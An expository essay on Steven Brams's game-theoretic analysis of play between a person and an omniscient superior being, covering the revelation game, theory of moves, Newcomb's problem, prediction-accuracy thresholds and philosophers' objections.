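# Brams's Superior Beings: Games Between a Person and an Omniscient Being

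## Brams's question and how to read his games

In *Superior Beings* (1983; second edition 2007), Steven Brams, a political scientist at New York University, studies small games between an ordinary person and God, or any other being with similar supernatural powers. Game theory is the mathematics of situations in which the result of each party's choice depends on what the others choose. Economists and political scientists mostly apply it to firms, voters and states. Brams asks how a being that was omniscient, omnipotent, immortal and incomprehensible would act differently from us, and whether we could tell the difference. He concludes that in many games we could not.

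Brams calls the being SB, for "superior being". In the book's second chapter, *The Rationality of Belief in a Superior Being*, he explains that SB may be God, some other religious figure or a secular force. SB need not look unusual. Brams retells a joke once told at Princeton about John von Neumann, the mathematician who co-founded game theory. According to the joke, von Neumann was a demigod who had studied humans in detail and could imitate them perfectly.

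Brams concedes that playing games with God may sound "fantastic if not absurd", but he argues that almost any relationship, friendly or hostile, earthly or not, is a game in the formal sense, since each side has choices and cares about the combined result. The approach also suits the God of the Hebrew Bible, who does not always get his way and often explains himself. The mathematician Karl-Dieter Crisman, who teaches at a Christian college, reviews three of Brams's books in *Game Theory Meets the Bible* (2016). He finds the approach reasonable and "not at all blasphemous", provided one keeps a proper respect.

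*Superior Beings* is part of a line of work that Brams pursued for nearly four decades. In *Biblical Games* (1980), he had analysed stories from the Hebrew Bible as games, many of them with God as a player. *Superior Beings* examined the powers such a player might have. This required a variant of game theory in which players take turns switching strategies and look ahead to where the switching will end, which Brams later developed into *Theory of Moves* (1994). For the 2007 edition of *Superior Beings*, he corrected some minor errors but did not rewrite the 1983 text in the newer vocabulary, because he thought the underlying theory would stay mostly the same. In the new preface, he wrote that he knew of no other attempts to apply game theory to such questions in theology and the philosophy of religion. He summarised arguments from both early books in *Game Theory and the Humanities* (2011).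 *Divine Games* (2018) then combined the two projects, starting with the abstract games of belief and prediction and moving on to Adam and Eve, Job, Pharaoh and Solomon.

### Reading a two-by-two game

Most of Brams's games have two players with two choices each, and so four outcomes. Each player ranks the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). A pair (x, y) gives SB's rank first and the person's second. The best-known game of this kind is the Prisoners' Dilemma, in which each player can cooperate with the other or defect:

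| | The person cooperates | The person defects |
|---|---|---|
| **SB cooperates** | (3,3) | (1,4) |
| **SB defects** | (4,1) | (2,2) |

The superpowers' arms race illustrates the ranks. In *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*, Brams finds it reasonable to see the race as a Prisoners' Dilemma, where "cooperate" means holding back and "defect" means building more weapons. Each side most prefers to arm while the other holds back (4), followed by mutual restraint (3), a costly race (2), and holding back while the other arms (1).

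If the person cooperates, SB gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the person defects, SB gets 2 by defecting and 1 by cooperating. Defecting is therefore SB's dominant strategy, meaning that it is better for SB whatever the person does. The game is symmetrical, so defecting is also the person's dominant strategy, and if both defect, the outcome is (2,2).

That outcome is also a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing only their own choice. If SB alone switches to cooperation, the outcome becomes (1,4) and SB drops from 2 to 1. If the person alone switches, the outcome becomes (4,1) and the person drops from 2 to 1. Mutual cooperation, at (3,3), is not an equilibrium, because either player can get a 4 by switching alone.

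Yet both players rank (3,3) above (2,2). Game theorists call an outcome Pareto-inferior when another outcome is better for both players, and (2,2) is the only such outcome in the matrix. The players reach it even though each player's reasoning is individually sound.

The numbers in the matrix only rank the outcomes, which is why game theorists call such a game ordinal. They don't measure how much a player prefers a 3 to a 2, and adding them together is meaningless, as Brams (1982) points out in *Belief in God*, the paper behind much of the book's second chapter. This is an advantage in theology, because nobody has to say how many units of satisfaction God takes in a person's faith. Brams wrote that the philosopher Richard Swinburne's calculations about the probability of God's existence "smack of bogus quantification". But ranks are not enough when chance is involved. To weigh a 90% chance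 of one outcome against the certainty of another, a player has to know how much better the first one is. The parts of the theory that deal with fallible prediction or random choice therefore need numerical payoffs.

Using ranks also keeps the number of two-by-two games small enough to examine them all. Each player can order four outcomes in 24 ways, which gives 576 matrices. Many of these are the same game with the rows, columns or players swapped, so only 78 are distinct. In 21 of them the two players agree on the best outcome, and the other 57 involve some conflict. Brams can therefore count how many of the 78 games are affected by a given power.

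### The four powers as features of play

In standard game theory, the players choose at the same time, or at least without knowing each other's choice. Brams models each of the four divine qualities as a departure from that rule.

Omniscience is the ability to predict the other player's choice before play. SB predicts the person's choice and picks its best reply, so in effect the person moves first and SB second. Brams makes the same observation about the reverse case, an omniscient human facing God. Prediction doesn't help a player with a dominant strategy. In the Prisoners' Dilemma, for example, SB's best reply is to defect whatever it predicts. Omniscience can change the result only where SB's best reply depends on what the person does. In those games it also matters whether the person knows that SB is omniscient, because a person who knows can take SB's reply into account when choosing.

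Omnipotence is harder to fit into a game, because a being that could make the person's choice would have no opponent. Brams instead gives SB a weaker power, in two versions. Both assume that the players can keep switching strategies after their first choices.

The version he calls moving power depends on stamina. Suppose the players take turns switching, so that play cycles around the four cells of the matrix, and that SB can continue forever while the person eventually tires. Brams (2011) writes in *The revelation game*, an adapted chapter of *Game Theory and the Humanities*, that SB hopes to "out-last" the person. The person has to stop at one of the two cells where it is their turn to move, so SB can rule out the other two as outcomes. The person will choose the better of the two that remain.

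With staying power, which Brams worked out together with Marek Hessel, SB holds off choosing until the person has chosen, and after that both may move and countermove. The Prisoners' Dilemma shows what this can do:

- If the person opens with defection, SB defects too. Neither can gain by moving away, and play ends at (2,2).
- If the person opens with cooperation, SB could grab (4,1), but the person would then switch to defection and bring both to (2,2). SB does better to cooperate. The person has no reason to leave (3,3) afterwards, since SB would answer a defection with one of its own.

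A person who looks ahead therefore opens with cooperation, and the dilemma goes away. This happens because the players can keep moving afterwards, not because one foresees the other's choice, although waiting for that choice sounds much like foreseeing it.

Immortality matters because it makes threats more credible. Carrying out a threat often hurts the player who made it, so someone who will play only once has little reason to do it, and the opponent has little reason to believe the threat. A being that will play every later round can accept the loss, because each threat it carries out makes the next one more credible. Brams borrows a distinction between two kinds of threat from Thomas Schelling, the theorist of nuclear strategy. A compellent threat is to stick with a strategy until the other player gives way, and a deterrent threat is to switch to a damaging strategy if the other player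 does what the threat was meant to prevent.

That leaves incomprehensibility, by which Brams means choices that the person cannot fathom. He derives them from mixed strategies, in which a player leaves the choice to a lottery with fixed odds. This protects a player whom a regular pattern would expose. In the most theologically interesting case, which Crisman describes, SB can detect the person's strategy only with some probability p less than 1. In certain games, SB's best policy is then to occasionally disregard what it has detected, which looks capricious to the person. Brams connects this with the problem of evil, the question of how suffering fits with a benevolent and righteous God, and suggests that behaviour which seems arbitrary may have a rational basis.

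This shows only that such behavior is consistent with rationality, not that any being behaves this way. Crisman finds the conclusion needlessly pessimistic and doubts that an analysis of God's "omni" attributes can be complete without benevolence, rectitude and love. Brams's framework can represent benevolence through SB's ranking of outcomes, since a loving SB would give weight to what is good for the person. In the limiting case, SB would rank every outcome exactly as the person does. Every game would then have a (4,4) outcome, and there would be no conflict for SB's powers to settle.

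### What Brams claims for the method

Brams says that *Superior Beings* is "emphatically not a work of science". He reports no experiments and cannot conceive of any that would test a supernatural being. In the last chapter, he calls his results "conceptual guides" for thinking about religious and philosophical questions. He argues for precision, complaining that philosophers have often described God's attributes in terms so nebulous or all-encompassing that they have little content. Defining omniscience as "predicts the other player's choice" is narrow, but one can derive consequences from it.

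Brams expects people to dispute the definitions and invites them to propose their own and see what follows. In 2011 he made the same offer about the players' goals, saying that anyone who disagrees with the preferences he assigns can change them and redo the analysis to see how robust the conclusion is. This is practical because the games are small enough to rework by hand. Crisman mentions a student who wrote a good paper around his own, quite orthodox, matrix for Abraham's near-sacrifice of Isaac. In a mostly admiring review of *Superior Beings* for the Mathematical Association of America, Vierling-Claassen (2008) thought it would be interesting to include the preferences that different faiths would assign to the two players. But a result is only as good as the preference rankings behind it, and swapping two ranks can be enough to make a paradox disappear.

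Other critics reject the whole setting. Open's *Playing with God*, a magazine review of *Divine Games*, makes two complaints. The first is that Brams weakens omniscience by saying that SB's supernatural properties "are not absolute". The reviewer argues that even a supremely talented human could not match the strategic skill of an SB whose omniscience was absolute. The second complaint is about common knowledge, the game-theoretic assumption that each player knows the other's strategies and preferences, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. The assumption fails here because a divine being knows things that nobody else can know. Game theorists usually deal with such failures by sorting an opponent of unknown character into possible "types", as a bank sorts borrowers, but the reviewer thinks it silly to try this when one side has foreknowledge.

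The reviewer is right that Brams dilutes omniscience, since his SB foresees only one choice in one game, whereas the omniscience of the theologians covers every truth. But this matters less than the reviewer supposes, because a two-by-two game leaves little room for skill. A being that knew the position of every atom would still face the same four outcomes in the Prisoners' Dilemma and, if it ranked them the same way, would still do best by defecting. More knowledge would help SB only if it gave SB new choices or changed what SB wanted.

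The complaint about common knowledge would also count against poker, where players hold cards their opponents cannot see, yet game theory can handle poker. SB's foreknowledge is part of the rules of Brams's games, and the person knows the rules. A more serious problem is that the person has to know how SB ranks the outcomes, and it is hard to see how anyone would learn the preferences of a being defined partly by its incomprehensibility. Brams relaxes this assumption in one chapter, where SB can benefit by deceiving a person who does not know its preferences, but he needs it elsewhere. In 1982 he supposed that the most difficult question about such a game was what God's preferences would be, if God exists. He took his answer from the Hebrew Bible, in which he found a God who wants people to believe in him and would rather not show himself.

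## The revelation game: should the being show itself?

A God who wants people to believe in him but would rather not show himself has a problem if those people want evidence. Brams modeled this problem in 1982 as the Belief Game, which he renamed the revelation game in *Superior Beings*. SB decides whether to reveal itself, and the person decides whether to believe SB exists.

Each player has a primary and a secondary goal. The secondary goal matters only between outcomes that are equal on the primary one.

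- SB mainly wants the person to believe. Its secondary goal is to stay hidden.
- The person mainly wants the evidence to bear out their choice, which means believing if SB appears and not believing if it doesn't. Their secondary goal is to believe.

These goals determine how each player ranks the four outcomes, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). SB gets a 4 if the person believes without a revelation and a 3 if the person believes after one. If the person doesn't believe, SB gets a 2 for staying hidden and a 1 for revealing itself. The person gets a 4 for believing after a revelation, a 3 for not believing without one, a 2 for believing without one and a 1 for not believing despite a revelation.

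| | The person believes | The person does not believe |
|---|---|---|
| **SB reveals itself** | (3,4) | (1,1) |
| **SB stays hidden** | (4,2) | (2,3) |

Brams imagines the person as "of scientific bent", neither a firm theist nor a firm atheist. He reasons that SB wants to hide because it can test its subjects' faith only by remaining inscrutable.

### Why SB hides and the person does not believe

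Staying hidden is SB's dominant strategy. It gives SB a 4 instead of a 3 if the person believes, and a 2 instead of a 1 if the person doesn't. The person has no dominant strategy, because belief is better if SB reveals itself and nonbelief is better if it doesn't. But a person who knows SB's preferences can work out that SB will hide. Nonbelief then gives the person a 3 and belief only a 2, so the person doesn't believe.

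Play therefore ends at (2,3), the game's only Nash equilibrium. Yet both players would be better off at (3,4), where SB appears and the person believes. The Prisoners' Dilemma has the same flaw, but here only SB has a dominant strategy. SB gets its second-worst outcome, while the person gets their second-best. In a note to the book's second chapter, Brams observes that the dominant strategy is a relative handicap for SB, because the person can count on SB to follow it.

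Omniscience doesn't help SB here because SB has a dominant strategy. In some other games, foreknowledge can harm the player who has it.

SB would gain if the person knew *its* choice. Suppose SB chooses first and the person sees its choice. If SB reveals itself, the person believes and the outcome is (3,4). If SB hides, the person doesn't believe and the outcome is (2,3). SB prefers a 3 to a 2, so it reveals itself. The same happens if the person can predict SB's choice accurately enough, even if not perfectly, and SB knows this. Brams finds neither arrangement believable. An agnostic, who doubts that God exists, is unlikely to assume that God has already moved, and human omniscience is no easier to accept. Brams therefore has each player choose without knowing the other's choice.

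That assumption is questionable, because a revelation is by definition something the person notices. A person could resolve to believe only if SB appears. An SB that knew of this policy would be choosing between (3,4) and (2,3), and would show itself. Brams is more convincing about silence. An agnostic can never be sure that SB's silence is final, since SB might still appear later.

In this game, "not believing" means suspending judgement, not concluding that God doesn't exist. Brams left out the strategy of believing in God's nonexistence because he thought a true agnostic would almost never find the evidence against God conclusive, though he acknowledged that the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson thought the evidence was decisively against existence. The rational course in the Belief Game is to remain an agnostic. This result challenged the theologian Hans Küng, who had rejected all proofs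 of God's existence and nonexistence but defended a "rationally justified" faith.

### Taking turns

The players reach (2,3) because each chooses once and cannot respond to the other. In the 2011 version of the game, Brams lets them respond, using the theory of moves. Its rules are:

1. Play starts at one of the four outcomes, the initial state.
2. Either player can switch strategy, which moves play to another cell in the same row or column.
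3. The other player can then switch in response.
4. The players alternate until the one whose turn it is decides to stay. That cell is the final outcome.
5. If play returns to the initial state, it ends there.
6. Each player looks ahead to the other's rational responses before moving. If one player wants to leave the initial state and the other doesn't, the one who wants to leave can do so.

Suppose play starts at (2,3), with SB hidden and the person unbelieving. If SB moves first, play can go around the matrix through (1,1), (3,4) and (4,2), and back to (2,3). To find out where it will stop, the players start from the last possible move and reason backwards:

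| Cell | Whose turn | Rank from staying | Rank from moving | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4,2) | The person | 2 | 3, since play ends at (2,3) | Move |
| (3,4) | SB | 3 | 2, since the person would then move to (2,3) | Stay |
| (1,1) | The person | 1 | 4, since SB will stay at (3,4) | Move |
| (2,3) | SB | 2 | 3, since the person will move to (3,4) | Move |

SB therefore reveals itself, the person comes to believe, and play stops at (3,4). SB would prefer to hide again and get a 4, but it foresees that the person would then stop believing. The person has no reason to move first, because if they began by believing, SB would be at (4,2), its favourite outcome, and would stay there.

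Brams calls (3,4) a nonmyopic equilibrium, meaning an outcome that players who look ahead in this way will not leave. Play ends there from every starting point except (4,2), where the person already believes in a hidden SB and neither player moves. SB has its best outcome, and the person cannot gain by giving up belief, because SB would reveal itself, the person would believe again, and SB would go back into hiding. That would return play to its starting point, where the fifth rule ends it. The same person will abandon belief in a hidden SB if play started at (2,3) but not if it started at (4,2), so the outcome depends heavily on the history of the game and on a somewhat artificial stopping rule.

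The solution also requires SB to pass through (1,1), its worst outcome, on the way to a better one. In Brams's theory, only the final outcome matters, but a being that minded even temporary rejection might hesitate.

It is hard to see how SB could take back a revelation. Brams replies that the game may last a very long time. Over that time, a revelatory experience loses its immediacy and doubts arise, so SB has to reveal itself again if it wants to be believed on the evidence.

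### Outlasting the person

Brams then drops the fifth rule, since it may be arbitrary to pick out one cell as the starting point. Under his replacement, a player stops switching only on reaching their own best outcome. The players could then cycle forever from (2,3) through (1,1), (3,4) and (4,2), because neither has a 4 on their own turn. SB's turns come at (2,3) and (3,4), where it has a 2 and a 3, and the person's come at (1,1) and (4,2), where they have a 1 and a 2.

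If SB has moving power, it can outlast the person, who has to stop at (1,1) or (4,2) and will choose (4,2). This is SB's best outcome, belief without revelation. If the person could outlast SB instead, SB would have to stop at (2,3) or (3,4) and would choose (3,4), the person's best outcome. The person ends up believing in both cases, but has evidence for the belief only when they can outlast SB.

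Brams doubts that (4,2) would last. It satisfies the person's wish to believe but not the stronger wish for evidence, so a person who recovers their strength may restart the cycle. He suggests that people may move between belief and nonbelief over a lifetime as apparent evidence comes and goes. He extends the idea to whole societies, in which memories of revelation fade over generations and religious revival alternates with decline.

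The model gives a possible reason for religious belief to fluctuate, but the fluctuations are poor evidence for it because wars, schooling and prosperity could cause them without any SB. To tell the difference, one would need to observe SB's moves independently of the changes in belief they are supposed to explain.

### Changing the preferences

The paradox depends on SB's reluctance to appear. Brams shows this by supposing that SB prefers to reveal itself to believers but still prefers to hide from nonbelievers. Revelation with belief then becomes (4,4), and belief without revelation becomes (3,2). Brams calls (4,4) the evident rational outcome.

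The bad outcome, (2,3), is still an equilibrium alongside (4,4), because SB would lose by revealing itself to someone who kept disbelieving, and the person would lose by believing in an SB that stayed hidden. The players therefore have to trust each other to reach (4,4). Trust was not enough in the original game, because SB would have hidden even if it were certain that the person believed. If SB also preferred to reveal itself to unbelievers, revelation would be its dominant strategy and (4,4) would be the only equilibrium.

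A change on the person's side has a different effect. In *The Revelation Game*, a page on the Internet Infidels website, a writer who signs as "mathew" gives the person the primary goal of receiving evidence for SB's existence, whether or not they act on it. Believing remains the secondary goal. With SB's rank first, the matrix becomes:

| | The person believes | The person does not believe |
|---|---|---|
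| **SB reveals itself** | (3,4) | (1,3) |
| **SB stays hidden** | (4,2) | (2,1) |

Belief is now dominant for the person, who gets a 4 instead of a 3 if SB appears and a 2 instead of a 1 if it doesn't. SB still hides, and the outcome is (4,2), which is SB's best and doesn't require moving power. The paradox is gone because no other outcome is better for both players.

The two versions are easy to confuse. Brams's 2011 article first appeared with this second ranking in its text but the original one in its table. The editors corrected the text after a reader pointed out the mismatch. Another reader then argued that the uncorrected text was right, because the article described the person's primary goal as having evidence about SB's existence or nonexistence.

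Brams's original ranking better describes someone with a scientific bent. In the other version, the person would rather see the evidence and reject it than believe without any, which is odd for someone who cares about evidence. For both versions, mathew makes the fair complaint that SB hides because the modeller has made hiding one of its goals. This is close to circular. But the game also shows that hiding will leave both players worse off than they need be, which is less obvious from the goals alone. The game also requires that people can simply decide to believe something, which mathew doubts.

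SB's taste for concealment has some independent support. In *The Concealment Argument*, the economist Eric Rasmusen (2015) collects biblical passages suggesting that God does not wish to be provable, among them Isaiah's "thou art a God that hidest thyself". If such a God exists and is powerful enough to evade investigators, every attempt to prove his existence will fail. Every valid attempt will also fail if he doesn't exist. Rasmusen draws the odd conclusion that a proof that persuaded everyone would show that this God did not exist, since he would have prevented it.

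But Rasmusen also thinks that very few other purported gods want to be unprovable. A god would more typically want to be provable, to receive more worship and sacrifices. Brams's ranking therefore fits a particular religious tradition better than it fits superior beings in general. Even within that tradition it fits imperfectly, because Rasmusen's God wants to convince some people and not others, and may do so through private revelations that the recipients cannot credibly pass on. Brams's game has only one person, so it cannot distinguish between revelation to someone and revelation to everyone.

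### A being that may not exist

The first reader to comment on Brams's 2011 article asked why SB had no strategy corresponding to not existing. Brams had already addressed this in 1982. In that version, SB can either establish its existence or not, and Brams notes that it may not be established either because God is hiding or because there is no God. The agnostic cannot tell which, because a God with the assumed preferences would hide, so one would expect silence in either case.

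It makes more sense to treat SB's nonexistence as a fact about which the person is uncertain, because a being cannot choose not to exist. Adding this uncertainty leaves the result of the simple game unchanged. If SB exists, it hides, and if it doesn't exist, nothing appears. In both cases the person gets a 3 for suspending judgement and a 2 for believing, so suspending judgement is better however likely they think SB is to exist. Seeing no revelation should not change their estimate of that likelihood, because none would occur in either case.

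The complaint is stronger against the theory of moves. Under that theory, an SB that was hidden from an unbeliever would reveal itself, because it could foresee that the person would then believe. Continued silence would therefore be evidence that no such SB exists. The two ways of solving the game lead to different conclusions about what an agnostic should infer from silence.

The stakes may also matter. Brams's person cares about having evidence in this life and doesn't consider an afterlife. The 17th-century philosopher Blaise Pascal argued that one should believe in God because of the afterlife. If God exists, belief brings infinite bliss, and if he doesn't, the believer loses only a few years to self-delusion. In this argument, known as Pascal's wager, only the human makes a decision.

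The political scientist Ahmer Tarar (2017) makes the deity a decision-maker too in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Pascal’s Wager*. Tarar finds one equilibrium in which the human wagers that the deity exists and another in which the human does not. In both, each player's choice is a best reply to the other's, so this condition alone can't determine which equilibrium rational players will reach. Tarar concludes that the wager is indeterminate. Pascal's argument therefore no longer compels belief, but belief can still be rational, whereas nonbelief was the only rational result in Brams's simple game.

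Both Pascal and Brams also assume that there is only one possible God. Tim Poston objected to this in another comment on Brams's article. Some believers consider the worship of a rival god worse than atheism, so a person who bets on the wrong god may do worse than one who bets on none.

### Would a perfectly good being play?

The philosopher Paddy Jane McShane (2014) rejects Brams's model in *Game theory and belief in God* and argues more generally that any game-theoretic model with God and a human as players can succeed only by giving up the assumption that God is omnibenevolent, or perfectly good.

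This objection arises in Brams's game because SB's favourite outcome is (4,2), in which the person believes without the evidence they wanted. SB could give a believer their best outcome by revealing itself, and would still get its own second-best, so its refusal looks selfish. An SB that shared the person's ranking would reveal itself.

But a good being need not want for people exactly what they want for themselves. Loving parents often refuse their children things. If faith without proof were better for people than faith with it, a benevolent SB might hide for a person's sake, and its preferences could still conflict with that person's. The general objection holds only if perfect goodness rules out such conflicts. Rasmusen's God is harder to defend this way because he wants some people to remain unconvinced.

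The defence also works better for (4,2) than for (2,3), the outcome of the simple game, because at (2,3) the person has no faith for concealment to test or improve. A benevolent SB that foresaw this would have a reason to show itself, unless it thought belief based on evidence was worth less to the person than no belief at all. That view would reverse the order of SB's goals, since Brams's SB puts being believed ahead of staying hidden.

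## Newcomb's problem and how accurate a predictor must be

In the revelation game, SB would show itself if the person could predict its choice accurately enough. To work out how accurate the prediction must be, Brams uses the idea of partial omniscience in *Superior Beings*, meaning the ability to predict the other player's choice with a probability p below 1. He starts from Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised in 1960.

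A being with an excellent record of predicting people's choices offers a person two boxes. The first contains $1,000, and the second contains either $1 million or nothing. The person can take both boxes or only the second. The being has put the million in the second box if it predicted that the person would take only that box, and has left it empty if it predicted that they would take both. The person knows these rules but not the prediction.

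| | The million is in the second box | The second box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| **The person takes only the second box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **The person takes both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes is the dominant strategy, because it brings an extra $1,000 whatever the being predicted. But people who take both will almost always find the second box empty, while those who take only the second will almost always get the million. A person who wants the higher expected payoff (the average of the possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities) should therefore take only the second box.

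The philosopher Robert Nozick, who first published the puzzle, reviewed readers' solutions for Martin Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, a 1974 column in *Scientific American*. Of the first 148 letters, 89 favoured taking one box and 37 favoured taking both. In a 2020 survey cited in *Newcomb's problem* on Kris Yotam's wiki, more professional philosophers chose both boxes (39.0%) than one (31.2%).

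### Betting on the prediction

In *Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma*, Brams (1975) adopted John Ferejohn's proposal for reconciling the two principles. Ferejohn changed the columns of the matrix so that the person is uncertain about whether the being has predicted correctly, not about what is in the box.

| | The prediction is correct | The prediction is incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **The person takes only the second box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
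| **The person takes both boxes** | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Neither choice dominates now. Taking one box is better if the prediction is correct, and taking both is better if it isn't, so the person has to consider how likely each case is. If the being is right with probability p, the expected payoff is $1,000,000 × p for one box and $1,000 × p + $1,001,000 × (1 − p) for two. When p is 90%, these payoffs are $900,000 and $101,000.

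The two payoffs are equal when p is 0.5005. Above this threshold, the person does better by taking one box, so the being needs to predict only slightly better than a coin toss. The threshold is so low because the million is so much larger than the thousand. The calculation assumes that every dollar is worth the same to the person. Someone who valued the millionth dollar less than the first would have a somewhat higher threshold.

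### Making the problem symmetrical

The person in Newcomb's problem ranks the four outcomes as a player in the Prisoners' Dilemma does. The best is taking both boxes when the million is there, which corresponds to defecting against someone who cooperates. The second best is getting only the million (mutual cooperation), the third is getting only the thousand (mutual defection), and the worst is getting nothing (cooperating with a defector). Newcomb's problem doesn't specify the being's payoffs, but Brams showed that if they are of the same kind, the result is a Prisoners' Dilemma.

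He then let both players predict, treating one as a leader and the other as a follower. Suppose the follower cooperates after predicting that the leader will cooperate, and defects after predicting defection. If the follower is right with probability p, and ranks serve as payoffs, the leader's expected payoffs are:

- 3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p for cooperating
- 2p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 2p for defecting

Cooperation is better when p is above 3/4. This threshold is much higher than 0.5005 because the evenly spaced payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1 make the temptation to defect large relative to the benefit of the other player's cooperation.

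But the follower has a dominant strategy too. If the follower predicts that the leader will cooperate, the follower could get a 4 by defecting. The follower has a reason to cooperate only if the leader can also predict the follower's choice and would defect if the follower were going to defect. Cooperation therefore requires both players to be good predictors.

The theological version, one of the book's games between SB and the person, has a problem because Brams acknowledges that it "may be unreasonable to assume" that the person can predict SB. He finds the assumption more plausible for superpowers in an arms race, which can detect each other's actions with spy satellites and other means. A person has no comparable way to observe SB, and SB's incomprehensibility makes prediction even harder. If the person can't predict SB, the outcome is (2,2) even when SB is perfectly omniscient.

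### A general threshold

In *Stabilizing Unstable Outcomes in Prediction Games*, Brams and Kilgour (2017) generalised the calculation to games with only one predictor, which must have no dominant strategy. The predictor chooses its best reply to the move it predicts. The other player knows how accurate the predictor is, but not what it has predicted.

The predicted player's payoffs are as follows:

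| | The predictor expects cooperation | The predictor expects noncooperation |
|---|---|---|
| **The predicted player cooperates** | a11 | a12 |
| **The predicted player does not cooperate** | a21 | a22 |

Cooperating has an expected payoff of a11 × p + a12 × (1 − p), and not cooperating has one of a22 × p + a21 × (1 − p). Setting these equal gives the threshold:

**p = (a21 − a12) / [(a21 − a12) + (a11 − a22)]**

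The advantage of not cooperating when the prediction is wrong is a21 − a12, and the advantage of cooperating when it is right is a11 − a22. If both are positive, the player should cooperate when p is above the threshold. If both are negative, the player should cooperate only when p is below it. If only one is positive, the same choice is better at every level of accuracy. With Newcomb's payoffs, the threshold is 1,001,000 / 2,000,000, which is 0.5005 again.

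Brams and Kilgour looked for games in which good prediction leads to a cooperative outcome that is not a Nash equilibrium. By "cooperative" they mean that each player gets at least their second-best outcome. They found eight such games among the 57 two-by-two games of conflict. Five have no equilibrium unless players randomize. With ranks as payoffs, the accuracy threshold in each is 1/2, so any predictor better than chance is good enough. The other three have a single equilibrium that is worse for both players than the cooperative outcome, and their threshold is 3/4. In these games, the predicted player has to give up a dominant strategy, and the predictor gets its best outcome.

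They use one of the five to model the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The Soviet Union chooses whether to withdraw its missiles from Cuba, and the United States chooses between a naval blockade and an air strike. The Soviet rank comes first:

| | The US blockades | The US strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **The Soviets withdraw** | (3,3) | (2,2) |
| **The Soviets keep the missiles** | (4,1) | (1,4) |

The United States prefers to blockade if the Soviets are going to withdraw and to strike if they aren't. At every outcome, one side would gain by switching, so there is no equilibrium in which each side makes a definite choice. But if the United States can predict the Soviet choice with accuracy p, withdrawing gives the Soviets an expected payoff of 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, and keeping the missiles gives them 1p + 4(1 − p), or 4 − 3p. Withdrawing is better for them when p is above 1/2. If the United States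 is 80% accurate, for example, withdrawing is worth 2.8 and keeping the missiles is worth 1.6.

The exact threshold shouldn't be taken too seriously, because it comes from treating ranks as amounts. In another of the five games, where the predicted player has the same payoffs as the Soviets here, Brams and Kilgour raise the value of the best outcome from 4 to 9, which raises the threshold from 1/2 to 7/9 (about 78%). A greater fear of an air strike on missiles still in place would lower the threshold.

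The history doesn't quite fit the model either. The Soviets could see the blockade before they responded to it, as Brams and Kilgour acknowledge. They were unsure whether an air strike would follow. They may have withdrawn because they feared what the United States would do next, rather than because they thought it had predicted their choice.

### If the person could predict SB

Brams and Kilgour take their examples from international politics, but their game 48 has the same matrix as the revelation game. SB is the predicted player, and the person is the predictor. The person has no dominant strategy, as the model requires, and SB's dominant strategy of hiding leads to the (2,3) outcome that Brams found troubling.

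If the person believes only when they expect a revelation, SB's expected payoffs are the same as the leader's in the Prisoners' Dilemma, which are 1 + 2p for revealing itself and 4 − 2p for hiding. As in that game, the threshold is 3/4, and SB does better by revealing itself when p is above it.

SB's position is Newcomb's problem in another form. Being believed corresponds to the million, since SB gets it only if the person predicts that SB will reveal itself. Staying hidden corresponds to the thousand, since SB can always have it. Suppose SB places a separate value on being believed and on hiding, and its payoff is the sum of the values of whichever it gets. The threshold is then 1/2 plus half the ratio of the value of hiding to the value of being believed. If being believed is worth twice as much as hiding, the threshold is 3/4. If it is worth ten times as much, the threshold is 0.55. Since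 hiding is only a secondary goal for Brams's SB, a threshold closer to 1/2 may suit it better than the one the ranks produce.

Even that accuracy could be hard for a person to reach. Against an SB that always hid, someone who always predicted hiding would have a perfect record, but they would be wrong the first time SB appeared. The formula assumes that the person is equally accurate whichever choice SB makes. This person is right 100% of the time about hiding and 0% of the time about revelation, which averages 50%, so SB would have no reason to reveal itself to them.

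### The causal objection

Two-boxers, who take both boxes, can accept this arithmetic and still reject the advice. They agree that one-boxers usually end up richer. But the being has already made its prediction, and nothing the person does now can put money in the box or remove it. Two-boxers deny the assumption behind all the thresholds above, that a player should count the predictor's likely response as a consequence of their own choice.

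Nozick considered a solution like Ferejohn's in his original essay and rejected it. Gardner's column gives Nozick's counterexample. A man doesn't know which of two men is his father. One of them died young of an inherited disease, and the gene for it also produces a tendency towards scholarship. The son would rather be an academic than a baseball player. Choosing an academic career would be evidence that he has the gene, but it would be absurd to play baseball to avoid the disease, because his choice cannot change who his father is. Two-boxers think taking one box to get the million is the same mistake.

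Ferejohn's matrix doesn't remove this difficulty. If the million is already in the box, the person makes the prediction correct by taking one box and incorrect by taking both. So whether the prediction is correct depends partly on the person's choice, unlike whether it will rain tomorrow. Taking both boxes no longer dominates in this matrix because the new columns combine what the being has done with what the person is about to do.

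The philosopher David Lewis agreed with Brams about the connection between the two problems but drew the opposite conclusion. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, Lewis (1979) imagines two prisoners who can each take or leave $1,000, and who each get $1 million if the other leaves the $1,000. Neither prisoner has to predict anything, but if they think alike, each one's choice is evidence about the other's, which serves the same purpose as a prediction. The average reliability needed for the two principles to conflict is (1 + r)/2, where r is the $1,000 divided by the $1 million, so it is again 0.5005.

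Lewis takes the sameness of the two problems as a reason to defect in both. A prisoner who takes the thousand is $1,000 better off whatever the other one does. His version also shows that the person wouldn't strictly need any power of prediction for SB and the person to cooperate, since it would be enough for them to reason similarly. But a human being and an incomprehensible one are unlikely to think alike.

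The objection applies directly to the three games in which the predicted player has a dominant strategy. Brams and Kilgour acknowledge the conflict in those games and simply assume that the player maximises expected payoff. The objection also affects the other five games. In the missile crisis game, a Soviet leader who thought the American choice was already settled would assign a single probability to a blockade, whatever he planned to do. If that probability was above 1/2, he would do better to keep the missiles, so confidence that the Americans expected a withdrawal would give him a reason not to withdraw.

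The predictor's record is the best argument against taking both boxes. In a version by Leslie (1991), someone has chosen 20,000 times, often at random at the last moment, and the predictor has been right every time. Leslie argues that a choice so closely tied to the contents of the box is as good as a cause for practical purposes. Such a record would make one doubt that the choice and the prediction were connected only in the ordinary way. But Lewis had already allowed for any degree of reliability, so a longer record alone would not change his answer.

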